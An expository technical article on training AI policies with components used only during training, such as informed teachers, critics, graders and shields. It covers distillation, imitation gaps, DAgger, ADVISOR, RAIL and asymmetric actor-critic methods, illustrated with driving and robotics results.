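# Large models used only in training: what a policy keeps when its teacher or critic is removed

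## Components used in training and removed before use

Developers often train an AI system with the help of a second component, which they remove before the system is used. This component may be a neural network larger than the system being trained that demonstrates the task, a model that scores attempts at it, or a safety mechanism that intercepts dangerous actions. It often uses information that the finished system will never receive, such as the exact position of every car on a simulated road.

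### Basic terms

A puzzle that researchers have used since the 1990s can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, with equal odds for each. In the version in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025), the player can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and opening the wrong door gives 0. Listening gives a reward of -0.1 and reveals where the tiger is.

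The tiger's location is the *hidden state*, a fact that affects the outcome but that the player cannot see. An *observation* is what the player receives, here the sound behind a door. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, such as the 1 for the correct door. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, such as "listen, then open the correct door". In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement learning* builds a policy by trial and error. The program plays many rounds, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Here it should produce a policy that listens first, which earns 0.9 a round, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

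In *distillation*, a student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability. For a photograph of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than "carrot". Hinton and colleagues trained the student on all of these probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without any safeguard against overfitting, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

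The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 87% of the threes in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its bias against that digit. They chose the size of the correction using the test itself, which inflates the higher figure. Distillation can evidently transfer behaviour that none of the student's examples contain.

A student can train on the teacher's examples (*off-policy*) or on situations and text that it produced itself (*on-policy*). *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover and makes further mistakes. On-policy distillation is more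 like having a coach grade each move of the novice's own game.

### Teachers, critics, graders and shields

A training-only component can give the student actions to copy, give it scores, or restrict what it does. Scores come from either a critic or a grader, and training uses the two differently.

| Component | What it contributes in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Actions or outputs to copy | A driving program with the position of every car shows a camera-only program when to brake |
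| Critic | An estimate of how well things will go from a given situation or action | A network estimates, after each movement of a robot arm, the chance that the grasp will succeed |
| Grader, or reward model | A score that is itself the reward | A model rates a chatbot's answers, and training pushes the rating up |
| Shield | A limit on which actions take effect | A mechanism replaces a steering command that would take the car off the road |

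A critic predicts rewards that come from another source, so the training algorithm can adjust the critic when an attempt turns out worse than predicted. But if a grader overrates a certain kind of answer, nothing else in the reward corrects the error, and the policy learns to produce more answers of that kind.

The roles can overlap. In on-policy distillation, the teacher evaluates the student's answers rather than providing demonstrations. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes how a student language model writes an answer and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. Thinking Machines turns the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities into a negative reward, so the teacher acts as a grader. Unlike a score, which changes only what the policy learns from an attempt, a shield changes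 what happens during the attempt. A shield that stays in the finished product is a runtime guard and no longer a training-only component.

### Why developers remove them

Components are most often removed to reduce delay and running cost. Hinton and colleagues wanted the accuracy of many networks averaged together, but running them all for every request was too expensive for a service with many users. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that, for language models, answering users typically costs significantly more than the initial training. A small model can also run on a customer's own machine, which helps with privacy.

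In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm using touch sensors, then ran it without them because they add equipment and upkeep. The teacher received the same inputs as the student, plus touch readings. On four simulated tasks, the teacher succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, the student in 77.5%, and a policy trained without touch data in 61.5%. On four physical tasks, the figures were 76.25%, 72.5% and 50%, though with only 20 attempts per task, the gap between teacher and student was three attempts out of 80.

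Results on individual tasks differed from the averages. In the simulated task of putting down a bottle, touch had raised success from 31% to 50%, but the student reached only 37%. At lifting a can, the student succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 68% for its teacher.

Other components cannot be used after training because they rely on information that is no longer available. A simulator has the exact position and speed of every object in it, but a robot in a real room lacks this information. Mathematics data sets include worked solutions, which a user's new problem does not have. Hospital records show how past patients fared in the weeks after an operation, but this is not yet known for a patient still waiting for one.

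### More capacity or more information

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed a theory of learning from information available only during training, which they called learning using privileged information. Their examples, which Gavrilov (2012) summarises in *SVM+*, include the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which are very hard to obtain, and an expert's poetic descriptions of handwritten digits, converted into scores for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness. In another example, which Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) also use in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, a pathologist's report accompanies each biopsy image in training. The finished classifier has to work from the image alone, since a surgeon in mid-operation cannot wait for a pathologist. The report can make learning faster. In the ideal case, a teacher that supplies exactly how far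 each example departs from the best rule reduces the number of examples needed from 100,000 to about 320. Vapnik and Izmailov concede that no real teacher can supply that, so the figure is a limit. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined the theory with distillation. In their method, a teacher trained on the reports assigns probabilities to the diagnoses, and a student trained on the images learns to match them.

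Their framework also distinguishes two ways a teacher can be better than the student. Hinton's teacher has the same input as the student but more capacity, while Vapnik's has richer input and can even be a simpler model than the student.

A student has a capacity shortfall when it lacks the size, data or training time to do what the teacher does with the same input. Busbridge and colleagues measured this in language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Better teachers helped a given student up to a point, then made it worse because it could no longer match them closely enough to benefit. In their formula for the effect, the shortfall shrinks as the student and its training data grow. The formula assumes that a student with unlimited size and data would equal any teacher. No experiment can reach that limit, but the formula fits their measurements to within about 1%.

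An information shortfall behaves differently. Let $z$ stand for what the student observes, $R$ for the fact that only the teacher has, and $A$ for the action. The teacher acts with probabilities $q(A \mid z, R)$ and the student with probabilities $p(A \mid z)$. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the smallest average mismatch open to any student is

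$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid z, R)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big)\big] \;=\; I(A; R \mid Z = z).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's action reveals about the hidden fact beyond what the observation already does. The student reaches the minimum by averaging the teacher's behaviour over every possible value of the hidden fact. In the tiger puzzle, the teacher always opens the correct door, so the averaged behaviour is to open either door with equal probability. The remaining mismatch is exactly one bit, and a larger network would not reduce it.

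The coin toss can also reduce the student's reward. Li and colleagues consider a version without listening, in which the left door pays 2 when it is correct and the right door still pays 1. A student that copies the informed teacher earns 0.75 on average. A policy that always opens the left door earns 1 on average, so here the student would do better without a teacher. The *imitation gap* is the part of the teacher's behaviour that the student cannot reproduce.

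In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) derived the same leftover term and compared it with what happens in training. When a language model learned from a larger model given the same input, the mismatch fell steadily. When it learned from a copy of itself given the reference solution, the mismatch dropped for a few steps and then levelled off near where it had started.

The result depends on the observation not determining the hidden fact. In mathematics, the answer follows from the problem, so a stronger student can work out part of what the teacher was given. Hossain and colleagues cut failed solutions off partway and had the models continue from there. At 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher, a copy of the model given the reference solution, recovered the correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. At 4 billion parameters, the teacher recovered it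 67% of the time and the student 50%.

Memory can also help a robot fill in missing information. A single camera image does not show speed, but several in a row usually do. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) gave students the last three observations in simulated walking and running tasks. They compared distillation from a teacher that had the full state with reinforcement learning that did not use it. They show theoretically that distillation can compete when the motion is predictable, but that randomness can leave an error no student can remove. In the experiments, distillation did worse relative to reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. A bigger student, or one with a longer memory, may therefore recover some of the information that first seems missing. Neither would help in the tiger puzzle before the player listens, because the player has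 not yet observed anything that indicates where the tiger is.

### What results from training describe

Results that developers gather while the component is present measure the student and the component together. Suppose the student attempts a dangerous action with probability $u$ at each decision, and the component fails to stop such an action with probability $m$. The accident rate during training is then $u \times m$. A rate of one accident in 100,000 decisions could come from a student that attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions and a component that misses one attempt in 100, or from a student that attempts one once in 100 decisions and a component that misses one attempt in 1,000. Without the component, the accident rate would be one in 1,000 in the first case and one in 100 in the second, and developers cannot determine from the accident record which case applies.

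A log of blocked actions would help distinguish these cases. But it would provide little evidence of what the student does after a mistake, because the component kept most mistakes from taking effect.

The same problem takes other forms with teachers and graders. If developers measure a student's agreement with its teacher only in situations that the teacher's own actions produced, the result covers only those situations. A high score from a grader shows that the grader rates the behaviour highly, but the behaviour may not be what the developers wanted. To judge whether a policy is safe to act alone, developers need to know how often it fails when it has only the observations available in use and no training component to advise, score or overrule it.

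## A camera-only driver taught by one that sees everything

In 2019, programs that learned to drive from camera images were still unreliable, even in simulated towns. Most learned by imitation. A network received camera images recorded while an expert drove, and was trained to match what the expert did. From the same examples, it had to learn both what the images showed and how to respond. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) separated these problems by training one driver that received a perfect map, then using it to teach another that had only a camera.

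### Learning by Cheating

The researchers worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A handwritten autopilot with access to the simulator's internal state drove for about four hours in one town, producing 157,000 frames. The teacher, a neural network, learned to copy the autopilot from a bird's-eye map showing the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It output a series of points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller converted these into steering, throttle and brake. Rotating or shifting the map slightly also let the researchers train the teacher to recover when the car had drifted out of position.

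The student received the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". It first learned to match the teacher's points on the autopilot's recorded drives. Then the student drove by itself, and the teacher chose points for each situation the student reached. This second stage is a form of DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The teacher also chose points for all four possible instructions at once, so at every junction the student learned how to turn left, turn right and go straight on, whichever way the car was going.

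Chen and colleagues tested these ingredients separately, on routes with several turns, in a town and weather new to the student. A student that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of the routes. Adding the teacher alone gave 16%. Also training on the student's own driving raised this to 64%, having the teacher answer for all four instructions instead raised it to 96%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The map alone therefore did not help. The gain came from being able to query the teacher for any position and any instruction, which is impossible with a recording of an expert.

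They also tried a more obvious design, in which one network draws the map from the camera image and another drives from that map. It completed about 30% of the routes in the new town. With more varied driving in its training data, it completed about 65% at best. When the images were slightly unfamiliar, the first network drew wrong maps and the driving network then failed.

On CARLA's original benchmark, the finished student completed every route in the new town and new weather, including those with traffic, where the strongest earlier system completed 90%. A run there counts as successful if the car arrives in time, even if it hits something or runs a red light. The stricter NoCrash benchmark fails any run with a serious collision. In its hardest setting, dense traffic in a new town and new weather, the student succeeded in 85% of runs and the earlier system in 67%. The student also had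 at least ten times fewer collisions and red-light violations in most conditions.

Pedestrians had little effect on these results, because the pedestrian autopilot did not work in that version of CARLA. Chen and colleagues reran the earlier system on that version and found no sign that the task had become easier. In the next version, which had new graphics and revised pedestrian behaviour, the success rates in the hardest setting were 39% for the student, 45% for the teacher and 59% for the autopilot. Results varied too much between runs to measure the gap between student and teacher. The comparison is clearer in the same town without traffic, where the teacher completed every route and the student completed 70%. No road user was hidden in those runs, so the 30-point gap reflects the student's trouble interpreting images in unfamiliar weather.

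Researchers soon trained legged robots in the same way. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee and colleagues gave a simulated teacher the shape and friction of the ground, then used it to train a student that had only the robot's internal sensors and a memory of recent movement. Kumar and colleagues used a similar scheme in *RMA* (2021). A robot can infer some of the teacher's information from memory, because a slipping foot is evidence about friction, but a driver approaching a parked van has no such evidence about who is standing behind it.

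### What the best imitator learns

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave the imitation gap its name and a formal statement. Let $s$ be the full state of the world and $f(s)$ the part of it that the student observes. The teacher takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_T(a \mid s)$, and the student with probability $\pi(a \mid f(s))$. Imitation training minimises the average cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between the two:

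$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid f(s))\Big],$$

where $\mu$ describes how often each state occurs in training.

Now take all the states that produce the same observation $o$. The student has to use the same probabilities in all of them, so its average loss across the group is

$$-\sum_a \bar{\pi}_T(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o), \qquad \bar{\pi}_T(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\pi_T(a \mid S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big].$$

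This expression depends on the teacher only through its average behaviour, $\bar{\pi}_T$. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so the best possible student has $\pi(a \mid o) = \bar{\pi}_T(a \mid o)$. Its policy is the teacher's policy averaged over the situations the student cannot tell apart. The imitation gap is the difference between this averaged policy and the teacher's own.

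As in the tiger puzzle, copying the teacher's average behavior can leave a student worse off than learning alone. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point and requires a fixed code, which a player can discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, with the good door chosen at random every round. A teacher that knows the good door always opens it. A student that imitates this teacher can't tell which door is good, so it picks among the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point per round on average. If the student later switches to learning from reward, it also starts at a disadvantage because it has learned to avoid the door with the code.

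### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car regularly passes a parked van, and on 1 pass in 10 a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The teacher receives every pedestrian's position, so it brakes on exactly those passes. The student's camera shows the same van every time. By the result above, a student that imitates the teacher perfectly brakes at random on 10% of passes.

The imitator's braking has no connection to the pedestrian, so it fails to brake on 90% of the passes that have one. This amounts to a collision on 9% of all passes. Let a collision cost 100 and a needless stop cost 1. If the student brakes with probability $b$, its average cost per pass is

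$$C(b) = 0.1\,(1-b)\times 100 \;+\; 0.9\,b \times 1 \;=\; 10 - 9.1\,b.$$

At $b = 0.1$ this is 9.09, of which 9 comes from collisions and 0.09 from needless stops. For a car that always stops, the total is 0.9.

| Behaviour at the van | Same action as the teacher | Collisions | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 90% of passes | 10% of passes | 10.00 |
| Perfect imitator | 82% of passes | 9% of passes | 9.09 |
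| Always stops | 10% of passes | none | 0.90 |

Ranking the three policies by how often they match the teacher's action puts them in order from worst to best, so a developer who checked only this would choose the car that never brakes. The imitation loss includes the teacher's actions but not the consequences of getting them wrong, so it counts a collision and a needless stop as equally bad. If the consequences were included, stopping would be worthwhile even with the pedestrian there on only about 1 pass in 100.

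Many systems would do worse than the perfect imitator. The teacher drives on in nine cases out of ten, so a policy that always takes its most probable action would never brake here. A policy that minimises the average distance between its planned route points and the teacher's, as Chen and colleagues' student did, would never brake either, because the best answer under that loss is the median. Chen and colleagues did train more often on examples with large errors, which would give the braking cases more weight.

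A good human driver would probably do none of these things and would instead slow down enough to see round the van. Suppose the lost time carries a penalty of 0.2 and slowing down always reveals the pedestrian soon enough to stop. Slowing down would then be the student's best policy, but the teacher never demonstrates it. The teacher already has the pedestrian's position, so slowing down to look would bring it a penalty and no benefit, like listening in the tiger puzzle. A perfect imitator takes each action with the teacher's average probability across the possible situations, which is zero for slowing down, so it never slows down either.

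Experts in CARLA behave like the teacher in this example. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that these experts react to road users hidden from the student's sensors. They also pass other vehicles with very small margins, because they have exact speeds and accelerations that the student can only estimate.

### Why on-policy correction leaves the gap open

DAgger helped Chen and colleagues' student a great deal, but it solves a different problem. When a student trains only on its teacher's examples, one mistake leads to others. Ross and colleagues show that a student with error rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's drives can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ decisions. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 decisions per drive, that is up to one mistake per drive, compared with one per 100 drives if errors did not compound.

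DAgger starts with a record of the teacher's driving and trains a student on it. That student then drives, sometimes sharing control with the teacher in early rounds, and the teacher labels every situation along the way with the action it would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new student on the whole collection and repeats. After enough rounds, the best student $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

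$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi_T) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $J$ is the total penalty for a drive, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to it if the teacher takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the smallest average mismatch with the teacher any available student policy could achieve on the situations collected over the $N$ rounds. When $u$ is small, the penalty from mistakes now grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square.

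A better network can bring $\epsilon_N$ close to zero when nothing is hidden from the student, but not at the van. There, whichever policy is driving, the teacher labels the same image "brake" on 1 pass in 10 and "drive on" on the other 9. More rounds only give the student a more accurate estimate of the 10%. If mismatch means choosing a different action, the lowest achievable value is 0.1, and a policy achieves it by never braking. DAgger would even remove caution that arose by chance, because if the student slowed beside the van when nobody was there, the teacher would label the image "speed up".

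Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the effect in four simulated tasks that hide something from the student. In the first, the student has to reach a target corner of a grid without knowing which corner it is. In the second, it crosses a grid of obstacles while seeing only the three cells in front of it. In the third, it collects boxes in a room using a camera. The fourth is a running task with half of the picture missing. The teachers had perfect scores on the first three. Students that copied recorded behaviour succeeded 24% of the time at finding the corner, 12% at crossing the grid and 28% at collecting boxes. DAgger raised these figures to 38%, 15% and 84%, but made the running student worse.

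The large improvement in box collecting suggests that drift into unfamiliar situations had caused much of the failure there. To test whether missing information caused the rest, the researchers gave that information to the students. Both methods then scored 100% on the first three tasks and came within about 4% of the teacher on the fourth.

### Switching between imitation and reward

The labels "brake" and "drive on" contain no trace of the hundredfold difference in cost. One way to restore it is to let the student learn from reward wherever it cannot copy the teacher. This is the approach of ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose. They add a second output to the student's network and train it only to imitate. If this auxiliary policy reproduces the teacher's action in some state, the student evidently has the information it needs, and imitation gets a high weight. If it fails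 to, the weight shifts to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\text{loss}(s) = w(s)\times\text{imitation loss} + \big(1-w(s)\big)\times\text{reward loss}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}.$$

The distance $d(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly trust in the teacher falls as the two diverge.

The setting of $\alpha$ matters in the van example. The auxiliary policy would brake 10% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the imitation weight is 0.1 when the pedestrian is present but 0.9 when nobody is there, so imitation would still push the student strongly to drive on. A larger $\alpha$ reduces that push. Weihs and colleagues also describe a distance that uses the largest mismatch over all states that look the same to the student, which would give a weight of 0.1 on every pass.

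In a version of the door game, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Pure imitation scored -0.59 at best and pure reinforcement learning 0, while methods that combined the two in fixed ways stayed below 0. In a more realistic task, navigating to a given position in scanned buildings, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training, but reinforcement learning finished with a slightly higher success rate (31.6% against 29.9%).

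ADVISOR leaves the teacher unchanged, so the teacher loses no performance. But the student gets little help in the situations where the teacher has the most extra information. Li and colleagues tested ADVISOR on a simulated four-legged walker with part of its state hidden and found that it fell back to plain reinforcement learning. At the van, the student would have to learn about the pedestrian through simulated collisions.

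### Penalising the teacher for what the student cannot copy

Another approach changes the teacher. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever their actions differ:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student. The penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student could not follow it. A further term in training pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the student's. Computing the student's actions would normally require a camera image at every step, which is slow to simulate. The researchers therefore train a third network to predict the student's action from the teacher's observations, and produce images for only a sample of the steps.

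The simplest test is a maze with a safe path through lava. Only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes this path, and its students die trying to copy it. With the penalty, the teacher takes the longer way around the maze, and the student reached the goal in every test.

They also trained a simulated drone to avoid pillars using a camera with a limited field of view. Ordinary teachers were given the pillars' positions, so they didn't need to point the camera where they were flying. Students trained with DAgger pointed the camera an average of 79 degrees away from their direction of travel and succeeded in 8% of runs. With the full method, the angle fell to 32 degrees and success rose to 46%, without any reward written for looking ahead.

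Much of the improvement in success came from having the teacher and student share the final layer of their networks. Sharing the layer without the penalty gave 38%. The remaining eight points are weak evidence for the penalty, because each method had only three training runs. The evidence is stronger in a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera. Averaged over five runs, success was 34% with DAgger, 61% with the shared layer and 88% with the full method.

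Helping the student barely reduced these teachers' own performance. All of the drone teachers succeeded in over 98% of runs and all of the drawer teachers in 100%, and the penalised drawer teacher earned more reward than the unpenalised one. Performance dropped more in Mammadov and colleagues' tests of the same method. Teachers that had scored 100% fell to between 93% and 95%, and on the running task the teacher's total reward fell from 2,187 to 963.

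The outcome depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. At the van, the average mismatch between the original teacher and its best imitator is about 0.33. Always stopping would remove this mismatch but reduce the teacher's reward by 0.9, so it is better than the original behaviour only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.8. With a smaller weight, the teacher does better if it keeps using its private information, even with the penalty.

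### Training the teacher and student in small steps

Li and colleagues' guided policy optimisation avoids ever producing a finished expert. It trains a "guider", which has the privileged information, alongside a "learner", which does not. Each round has four steps:

1. The guider acts in the simulator and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider slightly.
3. The learner trains to imitate the improved guider.
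4. The algorithm resets the guider to behave like the learner.

Suppose the guider and the learner both start by braking at the van half the time. The reward pushes the guider towards braking with a strength proportional to 100 when a pedestrian is there, and towards driving on with a strength proportional to 1 when nobody is. The learner copies the average of these changes, weighted by how often each case occurs. The push towards braking is then 10 and the push towards driving on is 0.9, so the learner brakes more. This repeats after each reset until the learner always stops. A fully trained teacher would always brake when a pedestrian is there and always drive on when nobody is, so its actions would not reflect the difference in strength.

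Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with exact resets, the learner's updates match those of a standard reinforcement learning method applied directly to the learner. The practical advantage is that the guider does the difficult trial-and-error learning with complete information, and the learner only has to imitate it.

In simulated walking and running tasks with joint speeds removed and noise added, guided policy optimisation generally performed best. Methods that relied on a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the tasks, and their results got worse quickly as noise increased. On 15 tasks that require memory, guided policy optimisation usually beat both plain reinforcement learning and a version in which only the critic had full information, a design the next section examines.

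The method weakens the guider by design, since the reset repeatedly discards whatever the learner could not copy. In practice, Li and colleagues let the guider stay slightly ahead of the learner, within a set distance, because it then collects better experience. If that distance is too large, the original problem returns. On a hard card-memory task, the learner could not remember what it needed, the guider got too far ahead for the learner to copy, and the method did worse than plain reinforcement learning.

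### Hiding from the teacher what the student cannot see

The most direct remedy is to withhold the private information from the teacher. RAIL does this without requiring developers to list what to withhold. One network, called an encoder, converts the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. Training pushes the two lists to match when they come from the same moment and to differ when they come from different moments. The pedestrian behind the van is missing from the student's observation, so including the pedestrian in the teacher's list would only make the two lists harder to match. The teacher then trains by reinforcement learning with its list as the only input. After training, the developers replace the teacher's encoder with the student's and keep the rest of the policy.

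The reward must not influence the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let it, the teacher's encoder began to include private facts that raised the teacher's score, and the student's success at finding the corner fell from 100% to 28%. With the restriction in place, they correctly recovered the target corner from the teacher's numbers at the start of a game 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners.

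| Task | Ordinary teacher | Student-informed training: teacher / student | RAIL: teacher / student | Student trained on reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target corner | 100% | 93% / 37% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Cross the grid | 100% | 95% / 74% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| Collect boxes | 100% | 93% / 49% | 99% / 98% | 78% |
| Run (total reward) | 2,187 | 963 / 721 | 2,628 / 2,510 | 1,824 |

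*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), an earlier and shorter paper by the same researchers, reports the same student scores of 100% for the grid and 98% for the boxes.

RAIL's teachers lose almost nothing by these measures, but success rates don't count the extra steps a teacher takes when it doesn't know the target corner and has to search for it. The higher reward on the running task is weak evidence that restricting a teacher improves it, because the researchers had to slow the ordinary teacher's learning to keep its training stable. On the two grid tasks, a student trained on reward alone did just as well, so the teacher's benefit shows only in the tasks that use images. The method has no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns, and it needs paired observations from the same moments.

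For driving, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the teacher by hand. They started from an existing rule-based expert for CARLA and removed from its input any road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. That alone would not have been enough, because a rule-based driver that couldn't see the pedestrian behind the van would pass at full speed every time, and its student would copy it perfectly. RAIL's teacher can learn caution from the reward, but a rule-based teacher needs new rules, so they made theirs brake for visible hazards nearby, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

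They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. On routes of about two kilometres, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The expert's own score stayed at 73, although it completed 93% of the route on average instead of all of it. On much shorter routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from how the expert treats hidden road users.

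With a redesigned network, more data and more sensors, including radar, the best student reached 62 on the longer routes. In a large town it had not trained on, the student scored 4.0 and the original expert scored 58.5 on a version of the metric adjusted for route length. Training on that town raised the student's score to only 14.7. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to errors that compound because the student learned only from recordings of the expert. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

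## A robot trained with a critic that sees the full state

In *asymmetric actor-critic* methods, a student can benefit from privileged information without an informed teacher to copy. The student (the "actor") acts on its own observations throughout training. Only the critic receives the privileged information, and its estimates guide changes to the student.

### What two robots and their critics received

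Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, brought the method to robotics. They trained a robot arm in a simulator to pick up a block, push it forward or move it across a table. The policy received a colour and depth image of the scene and an image of the goal. The critic received the goal, the proposed action, and the exact positions and speeds of the arm and block. They randomly varied the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position to prepare the policy for real images.

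On the physical arm, the policy succeeded in all five attempts at each task. A policy whose critic had only images never succeeded. A student trained with DAgger to copy an expert that saw the full state succeeded in three of five attempts at picking up the block and in none at the other tasks. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the expert may have relied on information missing from the images. But Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the camera had an almost unobstructed view of the workspace, so missing information can explain only part of the failure. The full-state critic probably helped mainly because it did not have to learn to interpret images.

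The policy's and critic's inputs differed more for OpenAI's robot hand. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained the hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. At each step, the policy received 22 numbers and the critic received 85.

| Input | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip positions, block position and rotation still needed | With added noise | Exact |
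| Block's current and target orientations | No | Yes |
| Angles and speeds of the hand's joints | No | Yes |
| Block's speed and rate of rotation | No | Yes |

The researchers accidentally left the block's current orientation out of the policy's inputs, but this made little difference because the inputs included the rotation the block still needed, which conveys much of the same information. They deliberately withheld the joint angles because the real hand's sensors measure them unreliably.

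In simulation, the policy reached a median of 50 successful rotations in a row, the maximum. On the real hand, the median was 13 over ten trials. A policy trained without random variation in the simulator had a median of 0 on the real hand. The researchers did not report a comparison with a critic restricted to the policy's inputs, so their results do not show how much the critic's extra information helped.

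They did test memory separately. When only the critic had memory, the real hand's median fell from 13 to 3.5, about the same as the 3 it reached when neither network had memory, so the critic's memory did not make up for the policy's lack of it.

Robotics researchers still use this design. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), a legged robot's policy acts on estimates of certain quantities, and only the critic receives their true values.

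### How the critic changes the policy

Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far, and let $s_t$ be the full state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The critic $V(h_t, s_t)$ predicts the total reward still to come if the current policy continues. A typical update has four steps:

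1. The policy acts in the simulator using only the history. The program records the observations, actions, rewards and full states.
2. For each action, the program compares the critic's prediction with what happened next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) - V(h_t, s_t).$$

3. The program adjusts the critic to make these differences smaller.
4. The program adjusts the policy in the direction

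$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $J$ is the policy's expected total reward, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The difference $\delta_t$ is positive when the result was better than the critic predicted and negative when it was worse. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by $\delta_t$ makes the action more likely when $\delta_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

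The hidden state enters this formula only through $\delta_t$. The policy never takes this state as input, so developers can discard the critic after training without changing how the policy works.

OpenAI trained its hand with a version of this procedure that limits how much each update changes the policy. Pinto and colleagues used a version that shifts the policy's action directly towards actions the critic scores higher.

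### When hidden facts distort the update

Since the policy will never have the hidden state, scores that depend on it might seem likely to push the policy in the wrong direction. Baisero and Amato prove that this does not happen on average if the critic receives both the history and the state. Let $Q(h,s,a)$ be the expected future reward after taking action $a$, and $Q(h,a)$ the same quantity when only the history is available. Then

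$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[Q(h,s,a)\big].$$

Averaging the informed scores over the states that are possible given the history yields exactly the score the policy needs. The policy chooses its action from the history alone, so for a given history and action, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the same whatever the hidden state. Averaging over states therefore affects only the score, and the estimated update is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value is correct.

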